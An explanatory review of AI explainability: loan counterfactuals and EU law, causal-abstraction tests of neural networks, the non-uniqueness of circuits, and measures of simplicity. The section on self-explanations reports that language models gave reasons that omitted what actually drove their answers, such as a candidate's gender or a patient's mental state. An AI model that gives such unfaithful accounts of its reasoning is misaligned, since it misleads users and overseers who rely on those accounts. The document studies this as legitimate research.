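The Court's remark also concerns variations in the data, rather than changes in a person's life. A lender that told our applicant "If your income had been 35, we would have approved your loan" would give the kind of information the Court described, even though a pay rise of 4 would be enough. The judgment does not require firms to model how applicants' circumstances affect one another, or to suggest only changes that applicants can make.

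### Complying with the law without helping the person

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that technical explanations often create a "regulatory fiction", in which a firm formally complies with transparency rules but the customer learns nothing useful. Górski focuses mainly on the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. The directive entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing.

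In one of Górski's examples, a lender would have approved an applicant if they had been 50 or younger. The explanation is short and easy to understand, but the applicant can't become younger. It could still help them, since Górski notes that people can use evidence of age discrimination in legal proceedings. Górski's evidence that people struggle with technical explanations comes largely from methods such as LIME and SHAP, which left lawyers unsure what to make of highlighted passages. It is therefore weaker evidence against a counterfactual stated in a plain sentence.

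Górski also wants lenders to justify their decisions by setting out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, with an argument connecting them. We expect the same of judges, who give reasons for a ruling rather than an account of their brain activity. A good justification may have played no part in the decision, so the customer also needs a faithful explanation of how it was made. Górski's broad reading of the right includes both.

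People who want to contest a decision need different information from people who want to know how to get a better one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, point out that someone seeking recourse accepts the decision as correct, while someone contesting it believes it was wrong. A counterfactual can raise suspicion by showing that the lender would approve an almost identical applicant. One of the two decisions may then be a mistake, but the mistake could be the approval.

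Freiesleben and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that should, by a lender's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision. The lender may have used incorrect data. Other models that fit the evidence equally well may give different results for the applicant. Or the lender may have overlooked a decisive fact, such as a signed contract for a much better job. They argue that European law already gives people some rights to such evidence.

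Wachter and colleagues hoped that counterfactuals would help people find incorrect data, but Huang and Grote consider them inefficient for this. Suppose another applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 30, which should score 110, but a clerk types the income as 30, so the lender refuses. If told that an income of 35 would have been enough, the applicant will spot the mistake at once. But if told that savings of 40 would have been enough, which is equally true, the applicant may start saving and never discover the mistake.

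Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. This applicant could enter an income of 40 and savings of 30, see that the model approves, and realise that the lender must have used a wrong figure.

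## Can causal experiments explain the inside of a neural network?

An applicant who tries out different forms on a lender's model can learn how it responds but not how it reaches its answers, since two programs that work differently inside may refuse exactly the same people. The same is true of neural networks, and *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) gives examples among language models. Researchers have to experiment on the inside of such models to tell them apart. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that does this, looks for understandable algorithms in trained networks.

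Neural networks are unusually well suited to causal experiments. When a network processes an input, each unit produces a number called its activation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that researchers can measure and change these numbers with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather. An engineer can overwrite any activation partway through a run, see what comes out, and then repeat the run with everything else identical.

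### Replacing one sum with another

Because nobody can follow every unit, researchers propose a simple algorithm and test whether the network carries it out. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction to say what counts as passing. They treat both the algorithm and the network as structural causal models. An alignment gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of units, plus a rule for translating that group's activations into a value of the variable. It ignores any units left over. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if this holds for every intervention that has a counterpart in the algorithm:

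translation of (network after the intervention) = algorithm after the matching intervention

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) illustrates the idea with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose we think that it adds the first two, stores their sum somewhere, and then adds the third. We can test this as follows:

1. Run the network on 4 + 5 + 6 and record the activations at the place where we think the first sum is. If we are right, they represent 9.
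2. Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3, but replace the activations at that place with the recorded ones.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's. With its first sum set to 9, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network should output 12 instead of 6.

This is called an interchange intervention. Because the replacement comes from another run, we don't need to know in advance which activations stand for 9.

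An output of 12 supports the hypothesis, but with these numbers it doesn't show which pair the network added first. If the place held the sum of the second and third numbers, the swap would give 1 + 11, which is also 12. Taking the replacement from 2 + 5 + 10 instead would show which pair it was.

| What the place holds | Output after a swap from 4 + 5 + 6 | Output after a swap from 2 + 5 + 10 |
|---|---|---|
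| First number only | 9 | 7 |
| Second number only | 9 | 9 |
| Third number only | 9 | 13 |
| Sum of first and second | 12 | 10 |
| Sum of first and third | 12 | 14 |
| Sum of second and third | 12 | 16 |
| Sum of all three | 15 | 17 |

Researchers therefore run many swaps and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps where the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) used this score on GPT-2 small, an early language model that had been specially trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The paper compared the rival hypotheses at each layer to trace the calculation.

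We can't interpret a score without knowing how well guessing would do. Geiger and colleagues use a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Guessing would be right half the time, so a score of 50% is no evidence that a network follows a particular algorithm. With three possible shapes, there are only 81 inputs and 6,561 ways to choose one input to run and another to swap from, few enough to test them all. A small network they built by hand to follow the obvious algorithm passes every test. Language models have far too many possible inputs to test every combination, so researchers test a sample.

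### Finding where a value is stored

The network may not store the first sum in any particular unit. Suppose two units hold mixtures of the first sum, S, and the third number, z:

h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8z and h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6z

For 1 + 2 + 3, the activations are −0.6 and 4.2. For 4 + 5 + 6, they are 0.6 and 10.8. The next layer calculates S + z as −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂. Swapping only the first unit gives an output of 5.76, and swapping only the second gives 15.24. Neither is 12, so we might wrongly conclude that the network never calculates S.

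We can find S by rotating the coordinates to S = 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ and z = −0.8h₁ + 0.6h₂. We then replace S with 9, keep z at 3, and rotate back. The activations become h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 9, and the output is −0.6 + 12.6 = 12.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for such rotations automatically. It repeatedly adjusts a rotation so that swaps make the network's output match the algorithm's, while keeping the network's weights fixed. The method found perfect alignments for whether two things are equal and for whether one word's meaning entails another's. But the supposed representation of entailment was made of parts that identified the words themselves, so even a perfect alignment did not show how the network stored the relation.

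*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applied an extended version of the method, which also learns how many dimensions each variable needs, to the language model Alpaca. Researchers have since used the method to study how language models keep track of pronouns and handle syntax in several languages. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, such as the months of the year.

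Other researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that produces the behaviour by itself, and then try to work out what it calculates. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, traced circuits in a language model with 7 billion weights. Disabling them changed the probability of the model's output much more than disabling random parts did. This shows that the circuits matter, but not that they are the whole mechanism. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in behaviour.

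### When any network matches any algorithm

The search above allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) allows the translation to be any reversible function, however complicated. It proves that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task then counts as an abstraction of any network that solves the task. This result holds when the swapped values come from actual runs, as they do in practice.

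Suppose the network really adds the second and third numbers first. A swap from 2 + 5 + 10 should then give 16, but if the network added the first two numbers first, as hypothesized, it would give 10. If the activations still contain traces of all three numbers, a complicated translation can in effect compute the hypothesized answer from the numbers in both runs and set the activations so that the rest of the network outputs 10. The network then passes the test because the translation carries out the hypothesized algorithm.

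| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one. | This is true of text and digital images. |
| In every layer, different inputs produce different activations. | It seems close to true in practice. Sutter and colleagues prove that it almost certainly holds for untrained transformers, the usual design for language models, if we ignore rounding. |
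| In every layer, some set of activations would produce each possible output. | This can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce every output. |
| The network has enough units, in the right order, for the algorithm's steps. | This is likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms. |
| The network solves the task. | Researchers would seldom try to explain how a network does something it can't do. |

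The theorem shows that a suitable translation exists, but it doesn't show that software can find one from a limited number of examples. To test whether it can, Sutter and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as the translation. In one task, a language model reads a story in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". The proposed algorithm checks who is giving the mango and outputs the other person's name.

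They tried this on versions of Pythia, a family of language models, with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest had learned the task. Yet the complicated translations scored perfectly on untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. These models had no method for choosing the right name, so the translations must have supplied one. On the task of comparing pairs, the most complicated translation scored over 80% on an untrained network.

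Rotations gave much more plausible results. On the largest Pythia model, they came close to a perfect score only once training was complete, and the score rose roughly in line with the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify concluding from this that the model stores the information linearly, meaning along straight directions like those in the two-unit example, though they find the conclusion tempting. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

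### How complicated may the translation be?

Defenders of causal abstraction can reply that researchers should allow only linear translations. The philosophical defence *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) said there was no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. It also cited small networks that store sequences non-linearly, so the restriction could cause researchers to miss a real mechanism. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) accepted the restriction because a successful test shows less when the translations are more flexible.

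Another reply is that a translation should work on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a complicated translation on names that were not in its training examples, it scored low. This check is useful but incomplete, because the translations had done well on new stories with familiar names. A researcher still has to decide which differences between the training and test cases matter.

The translation therefore needs some limit, because otherwise a high score may reflect the translation rather than the network. The causal test does not determine where that limit should be. Researchers could fix the type of translation in advance, compare its scores on trained and untrained networks, or count the bits needed to describe it. Each option adds a judgement about simplicity to a test that seemed to be only about causes.

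Even a strict limit can fail. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a unit to a language model that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but that nothing else in the model uses. Another direction in the activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

To see the problem, suppose the first value is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman", and the second is −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The model writes "are" when the second value is positive and "is" when it is negative. "The man" is (−2, −1) and "the woman" is (2, −1), so the model correctly writes "is" for both.

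Suppose the search picks a direction halfway between the two. Swapping in the woman's position along this direction adds 2 to each of the man's values, giving (0, 1), and the model outputs "are". The subject's gender appears to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender value. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a parasite feature. They found such features in pretrained models on two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear translations only slightly more flexible than rotations. They acknowledge that their definition relies on an informal idea of two directions being causally independent.

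Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, responding to an earlier case of this kind, argued that such an explanation can still help people predict and control a network. That is fair if the aim is to make the model write "are". But an auditor who ran this experiment on a lender's model could conclude that it refuses people because of their gender, when it only stores their gender. Changing only the gender value would reveal the mistake in the made-up example, because the verb would stay the same, but in a real model the auditor would first have to separate the two directions.

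### Many explanations for one small network

A limited translation can also allow several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough to check every possible circuit.

There are different ways to check whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and accepts either. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms and found perfect matches for both in the same network. There were 159 perfect matches in total, counting the different places in the network where the algorithms could be.

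They also tried starting with circuits. They found 85 that did the task perfectly by themselves, and each could be read as a series of logical steps in about 536 ways on average. That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden units. Many describe the same algorithm in different parts of the network, which hardly matters to someone who only wants to know the algorithm, but others describe different algorithms.

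Widening the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because each task used a smaller share of the network, but the decline levelled off after four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

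Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that the evidence doesn't single out one explanation. Any explanation that works may be enough for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but not for an engineer who wants to know which algorithm it follows. Choosing the smallest circuit is of limited help. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a case in which two minimal explanations are mirror images, so simplicity can't be used to choose between them.

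These networks are tiny, but recent work finds similar problems in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of units that seemed responsible for an answer and tested every subset, in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The results also depended on the method of disabling a unit. Setting its activation to zero gave completely different results from replacing it with a value from another input, even for the same units, much as the colour used to cover parts of a photo can change which pixels seem to matter.

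Researchers disagree about how much alternative circuits differ in substance. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights and found that circuits with different parts carried out the same function. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuits from equally defensible analyses were not interchangeable. Both may be right, because the first paper varied the inputs and the second varied the analysis. The second result is more worrying for a company that must file an explanation with a regulator, since another competent analyst could have produced a different one.

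Researchers can avoid some of these problems by making weaker claims. *Same behavior, different mechanism* points out that one example is enough to show that some circuit of a given size can produce a behaviour, but researchers have to rule out every smaller circuit to show that none of them could.

### Testing the reasons a language model gives

Few customers can run experiments inside a network, but anyone can ask a language model why it gave an answer. We can test its explanation by changing only one thing in the question and seeing whether the answer changes.

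In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) described some of the skills and traits of a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and asked GPT-3.5 which was better qualified to be a nurse. In 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, the model chose the other candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations often mentioned age, traits and skills, but never gender.

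To do this systematically, Matton and colleagues had a second language model list the concepts in each question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and then rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They asked each version 50 times, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. They define the causal effect of a concept by how far the answers shift:

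causal effect = average, over the changed versions, of Σ P′(answer) × ln[P′(answer) / P(answer)]

P is the probability of an answer to the original question, P′ is its probability after the change, and the sum runs over the possible answers. If the probabilities stay the same, the effect is zero. For the nurse question, the first candidate's probability rises from 26% to 70% and the second's falls from 74% to 30%. The effect of gender is therefore 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74), or about 0.42.

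The researchers then measure how often the model's explanations present each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between these rates and the causal effects. It is 1 if the rates rise linearly with the effects, and negative if the model tends to cite less important concepts more often. Because 50 answers give only a rough estimate, the researchers use a statistical model that pools information across similar questions.

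They tested three language models on 30 questions designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. The table gives the scores with their 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

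The intervals are too wide to say with confidence which model was the most faithful, and all three models are now more than two years old. The individual cases are more informative. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping with a bake sale. One man is asking for help with measurements while the other checks the oven, and the model has to say who is "generally incompetent". All three models almost always answered that this could not be determined, and the two GPT models explained that the question was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, the GPT models often chose the man who was asking for help. The question was still just as ambiguous, so ambiguity can't fully explain their earlier answers. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the models not to judge people when a question mentions their social identity.

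GPT-3.5 scored 0.72 on this question, but its explanations mentioned wealth only 2% of the time, even though wealth had a large effect (0.28). The score was high mostly because the explanations always mentioned the men's tasks, which had an even larger effect, so a good overall score can hide the most important omission.

In one medical question, a young woman has collapsed at cheerleading practice and refuses food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but Claude never mentioned it in its explanations. The explanations always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07. A doctor who relied on these explanations would check the wrong evidence.

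The second language model sometimes makes mistakes when it rewrites a question, and the method can miss the effect of concepts that occur together. If a question mentions both a patient's weight and her refusal to eat, for example, removing one may barely change the model's answer because the other suggests the same diagnosis. Still, the method needs only questions and answers, so outsiders can use it on a model whose weights are secret.

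In earlier tests, reported in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) found that faithfulness depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. They concluded that people should not trust these explanations in general.

More recent evidence is more favorable to large models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) examined explanations in which a model edits its input in a way that should change its own answer. With each doubling of model size, the edit changed the answer 12 percentage points more often. The edits stayed close in meaning to the original text, so the larger models weren't succeeding just by rewriting everything. But this tests whether a model can find a change that alters its answer, not whether it reports everything that influenced the answer. GPT-3.5 could pass such a test on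 the nurse question by rewriting the candidates' skills, without ever mentioning gender.

Developers can also train models to give more faithful reasons. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses the example of Jordan, who stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The researchers insert the word "secretly" and check whether the model's judgement of Jordan changes. A faithful explanation should give the secrecy as a reason if the judgement changes, and not otherwise. This gives developers a clear training target even if they don't know everything behind the original judgement. But a model could learn to report the effects of inserted words correctly and still leave out the reasons for its original decision, which are what someone refused a loan wants to know.

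## What makes an explanation simple or elegant, and what does simplicity cost in accuracy?

Causal methods often rely on a preference for simplicity. ReX looks for small sets of pixels, and researchers who match a network to an algorithm have to limit how complicated the translation between the two can be. But an explanation that is simple by one measure can be complicated by another, and simplifying an explanation often makes it less accurate.

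### Elegance and parsimony

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* distinguishes elegance (syntactic simplicity), which means having few and concise principles, from parsimony (ontological simplicity), which means postulating few things or kinds of thing.

Parsimony and elegance often conflict. In the early nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. They could either complicate the laws or suppose that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. The extra planet made their theory less parsimonious but let them keep the elegant laws. In 1846 astronomers saw the planet, Neptune, through a telescope.

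We can face the same choice when explaining an AI system. Suppose a lender seems to approve applicants when 2 × income + savings, in thousands, reaches 100, but refuses a few who score higher. The more elegant explanation keeps this rule and adds a factor we can't see, such as a fraud warning. The more parsimonious one uses only income and savings, with an exception for each odd refusal.

Parsimony is also hard to measure. A network of a million identical units counts as a million entities, or as one if we count kinds of entity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, warn that counting entities treats a very complex entity the same as a very simple one. An explanation that mentions only "creditworthiness" postulates a single entity, but that word may stand for a formula with hundreds of inputs.

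### Simplicity among other virtues

Simplicity is one of many virtues that philosophers and psychologists have proposed for explanations. Zukerman (2024), in *A Brief Summary of Explanatory Virtues*, collects them and considers how they apply to AI. The table lists some of them, with a version of each for the lender.

| Virtue | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | It explains the same facts as its rivals with fewer assumptions. | One rule covers all the refusals, instead of a separate reason for each. |
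| Scope | It applies beyond the cases it was designed to explain. | The rule also predicts next month's decisions. |
| Unification | It explains more kinds of fact with the same content. | The rule explains both who gets a loan and how large the loan is. |
| Internal coherence | It contains nothing that someone added only to fix an isolated problem. | The rule has no clause that exists to cover one odd refusal. |
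| Consistency with other beliefs | It fits what we have good reason to believe. | The explanation doesn't imply that missing payments makes people reliable. |

The last virtue has to be applied carefully, because a model may have learned something false. If a model predicts a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who have asthma, a faithful explanation has to report this. Zukerman allows for such cases, noting that an explanation can describe how a model contradicts accepted knowledge without itself contradicting that knowledge.

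Zukerman also lists causal adequacy, which requires that the factors in an explanation could plausibly produce the outcome, but considers it irrelevant to explaining AI because an explanation doesn't cause the model's output. This seems mistaken, because causal adequacy concerns the factors the explanation mentions, and a savings figure on a form can produce a refusal.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen separates epistemic virtues, such as consistency and fit with the data, from pragmatic ones, which are reasons to prefer a theory whether or not it is true. In Zukerman's summary, he counts mathematical elegance, simplicity and unification as pragmatic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead treat simplicity as a sign of truth. Either way, there is a strong pragmatic reason to value simplicity when explaining AI decisions, since people can't use an explanation they can't follow.

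### Counting features and leaves

Machine learning researchers most often measure simplicity by counting the features an explanation mentions, the rules in a list, or the leaves of a decision tree, which are the end points where the tree gives an answer.

These counts depend on the form of the explanation. As a formula, the lender's rule fits on one short line and mentions two features. A decision tree that compares one feature at a time with a cut-off needs a different savings cut-off for every income below 50. If applicants report both amounts in whole thousands, the smallest tree that reproduces the rule exactly has 101 leaves. Another lender might approve everyone with an income of at least 40 and savings of at least 20. A tree needs only three leaves for that rule, but no weighted sum of income and savings can reproduce it.

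LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, includes a penalty for complexity in its search for a surrogate model. To explain one decision, LIME creates many variations of the applicant's form and runs the lender's model on each. It then looks for the simple model g that minimises:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the lender's model, and π gives more weight to variations closer to the original form. L measures how badly g matches f on these variations, and Ω(g) measures how complex g is, for example by the number of features it uses.

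Suppose f is the lender's score, and we vary the applicant's income and savings independently, each with variance 25. To keep the arithmetic simple, we weight all variations equally and let L be the average squared error. The table shows the result for two penalty sizes.

| Features in the surrogate | Mismatch | Total with a penalty of 10 per feature | Total with a penalty of 50 per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
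| None | 125 | 125 | 125 |
| Income | 25 | 35 | 75 |
| Income and savings | 0 | 20 | 100 |

With the smaller penalty, the best surrogate is the lender's actual formula. With the larger one, the best surrogate for the same model uses only income, so the applicant never learns that savings count. People who use LIME usually set a maximum number of features instead of a penalty, but that limit is also a choice about how much accuracy to give up.

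Statisticians disagree about the right penalty too. Two popular criteria measure fit by the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the data. The Akaike criterion then subtracts 1 for each adjustable number in the model, while the Bayesian criterion subtracts half the logarithm of the number of cases for each one, which is about 3.5 for 1,000 cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one way to reconcile them is to treat the first as a method for making accurate predictions and the second as a method for finding a model that is probably true.

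### Counting bits

Description length measures an explanation and its mistakes on the same scale. Imagine telling a colleague which of 1,000 applicants a lender approved, when the colleague already has their forms. We can send a rule, followed by a list of the applicants for whom the rule is wrong. The description length is the number of bits in the whole message, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question:

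description length = bits to state the rule + bits to list the exceptions

If k of the n cases are exceptions, listing them takes log₂(n choose k) bits, where "n choose k" is the number of possible lists. Suppose a short rule takes 40 bits and misjudges 50 of the 1,000 applicants. There are about 10⁸⁵ ways to choose 50 people from 1,000, so identifying the right 50 takes about 282 bits. A longer rule takes 400 bits but misjudges only 5 applicants.

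| Rule | Applicants | Misjudged | Bits for the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 282 | 322 |
| Long | 1,000 | 5 | 400 | 43 | 443 |
| Short | 10,000 | 500 | 40 | 2,858 | 2,898 |
| Long | 10,000 | 50 | 400 | 450 | 850 |

(We also have to say how many exceptions there are, but this adds the same few bits to both rules.)

The short rule gives the smaller total with 1,000 applicants, and the long rule gives a much smaller total with 10,000, although neither rule's accuracy has changed. We state the long rule's extra 360 bits only once, but each new applicant adds an average of about 0.29 bits to the short rule's list of exceptions and only about 0.05 bits to the long rule's. The totals are equal at around 1,500 applicants.

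This is a sensible way to avoid reading too much into a small dataset, since a few exceptions may be flukes. It is less suitable for deciding what to tell people. The short rule makes the message 121 bits shorter, but if the lender with 1,000 applicants uses that rule to explain its decisions, 50 people will receive a false account of why they were approved or refused.

In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) split the description length of a model's behaviour in the same way, into the complexity of an explanation and the information needed to correct it. They then look for the simplest explanation that reaches a minimum level of faithfulness, instead of minimising the total. Their reason is that someone explaining a model has access to the model, whereas a scientist has only noisy data. If we require an explanation to be right about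 99% of applicants, we choose the long rule even with 1,000 applicants, but if 95% is enough, we choose the short rule however many there are.

### The language in which we write the rules

The number of bits a rule takes depends on the language. Suppose 340 of the long rule's 400 bits spell out "monthly debt payments divided by monthly income". In a language with a single short word for this ratio, the rule might take only 60 bits. Its total for 1,000 applicants would then be 60 + 43 = 103 bits, which is less than the short rule's total.

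The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic example of this problem with his invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and was examined before a certain date, or if it is blue and was not examined before then. "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "All emeralds are green", but it predicts that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue. A more blatant trick would be to invent a one-letter word that means "exactly the people this lender approved".

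One solution is to count the definitions of new words as part of the message. If we have to define the debt ratio first, the long rule is back to about 443 bits. A definition takes the same number of bits however many cases there are, so it matters less as the data grow. With 10,000 applicants, the long rule gives the shorter message whether or not we count the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a similar mathematical result, that some measures of simplicity become independent of the language in the long run. But this doesn't help with small sets of data, or with an explanation of one decision.

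For a human reader, the relevant language is the one they already know. A customer may need a definition of "debt ratio" that a loan officer doesn't. Gauderis and colleagues accept that an explanation's complexity depends on the reader's goals, existing beliefs and abilities.

### Shorter descriptions of a network's insides

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied description length to the activations inside neural networks. They studied sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for something people can recognise.

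The usual measure of simplicity for a sparse autoencoder is how many patterns are active at once. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead estimate the number of bits needed to describe them:

description length ≈ L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

L₀ is the number of active patterns, B is the number of bits needed to state how strong each one is, and D is the number of patterns in the dictionary. One sparse autoencoder for the language model GPT-2 has 25,000 patterns, with about 65 active for each token (a word or part of a word). At 7 bits for each strength, describing a token's activations this way takes about 1,405 bits. Sending GPT-2's 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits.

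At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one pattern for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one pattern would ever be active, so by the usual measure this would be as simple as possible. But GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so picking out one text takes about 1,999 bits, which brings the total to about 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993 because it multiplies the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them.) None of these figures includes the dictionary itself, which would be enormous in this last case. The comparison also favours the sparse autoencoder a little, because the autoencoder loses some of the information in the activations and the other two descriptions don't.

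Counting active patterns can also lead researchers to split patterns unnecessarily. Suppose "red" and "round" each apply to half of all inputs, independently of each other. Stating whether a pattern with probability p is present takes −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average, so these two patterns take 1 bit each, or 2 in total. Replacing them with "red only", "round only" and "both" reduces the average number of active patterns from 1 to 0.75. But each new pattern has a probability of 0.25 and takes about 0.81 bits, so the description grows to about 2.4 bits. If "red" and "round" still applied to half of inputs each, but 45% of inputs were both, the three patterns would take only about 1.6 bits and splitting would be worthwhile.

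Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the idea on pictures of handwritten digits, comparing sparse autoencoders that reproduced the pictures equally well. The autoencoders with the most patterns active had learned small fragments, and those with the fewest had learned something close to whole digits. The shortest description used pen strokes that could appear in several digits. Strokes are easier to interpret than fragments, but the researchers judged this by looking at the patterns, on a task where people already know which parts are useful.

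A short description can be impossible to understand, as when compressing a document makes the file shorter but unreadable. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand each pattern separately, so that explaining several patterns together means only explaining each one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply a wider range of virtues to methods for explaining networks. They find that researchers usually study one circuit at a time and pay little attention to how circuits fit together, so these explanations do poorly on unification. They are more positive about compact proofs, a method that uses an explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least a certain amount. Without knowing anything about how the model works, we would have to run it on every input, but a good explanation allows a shorter proof. For example, suppose we know that the lender's score never falls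 when income rises. If the lender approves someone with savings of 30 and an income of 35, it must also approve everyone with the same savings and a higher income, so we don't have to check them. Nobody yet knows how to get useful proofs for much larger models.

More recently, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied similar ideas to a network's weights, splitting those of a small language model into simple pieces that add up to the original. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, but one piece takes only 2,000 numbers to describe. The method tries to minimize the number of pieces needed for any given input. To check that the other pieces are unnecessary, it searches for the combination of them whose removal would do the most damage. The researchers then used what they learned about the pieces to edit how the model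 predicts emotions.

Bushnaq and colleagues ask which description of a network should be short, and regard the length of a description of its weights as only a proxy. Gauderis and colleagues turn this concern into a test. If reorganising a network into new parts shortens its description by 300 bits, but explaining the new parts to a person takes an extra 400 bits, the reorganisation has made the explanation worse. We can calculate how many bits the reorganisation saves, but how many the explanation adds depends on the person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field still has no settled way to measure simplicity.

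### The case for using a simple model instead

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers to stop explaining complicated models in high-stakes decisions and to use models that people can read. One of her main arguments is that if a surrogate always matched the complicated model, we could use the surrogate and discard the original. So if the original is worth keeping, the surrogate must be wrong about some cases. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) repeats the warning for LIME and SHAP, and says that readable models are often preferable for high-stakes decisions based on data in tables.

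A surrogate can also predict a model's output for the wrong reason. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli describes a model that uses prisoners' age and criminal history, which both correlate with race, to predict whether they will reoffend. A surrogate might predict the model's scores well by using race, which is not one of the model's inputs. Zerilli thinks such a surrogate could still be valuable because it would draw attention to the correlation. But a prisoner who appealed by arguing that the model used race as an input would be mistaken.

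Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, accept that readable models may perform less well, but they show the benefits of one type, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and some terms for pairs of features. A model of this type for pneumonia patients had 56 parts, and doctors could draw a graph of each one. One graph showed the misleading fall in risk for patients with asthma, and a doctor who spotted it could set that part of the model to zero. Another showed the risk rising suddenly at age 86 and falling after 100, perhaps because doctors treat these patients differently. A surrogate might have revealed the same oddities, but editing a surrogate doesn't correct the original model. But 56 graphs are a lot to read, and a patient would need help finding the ones that mattered.

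### When simple models are just as accurate

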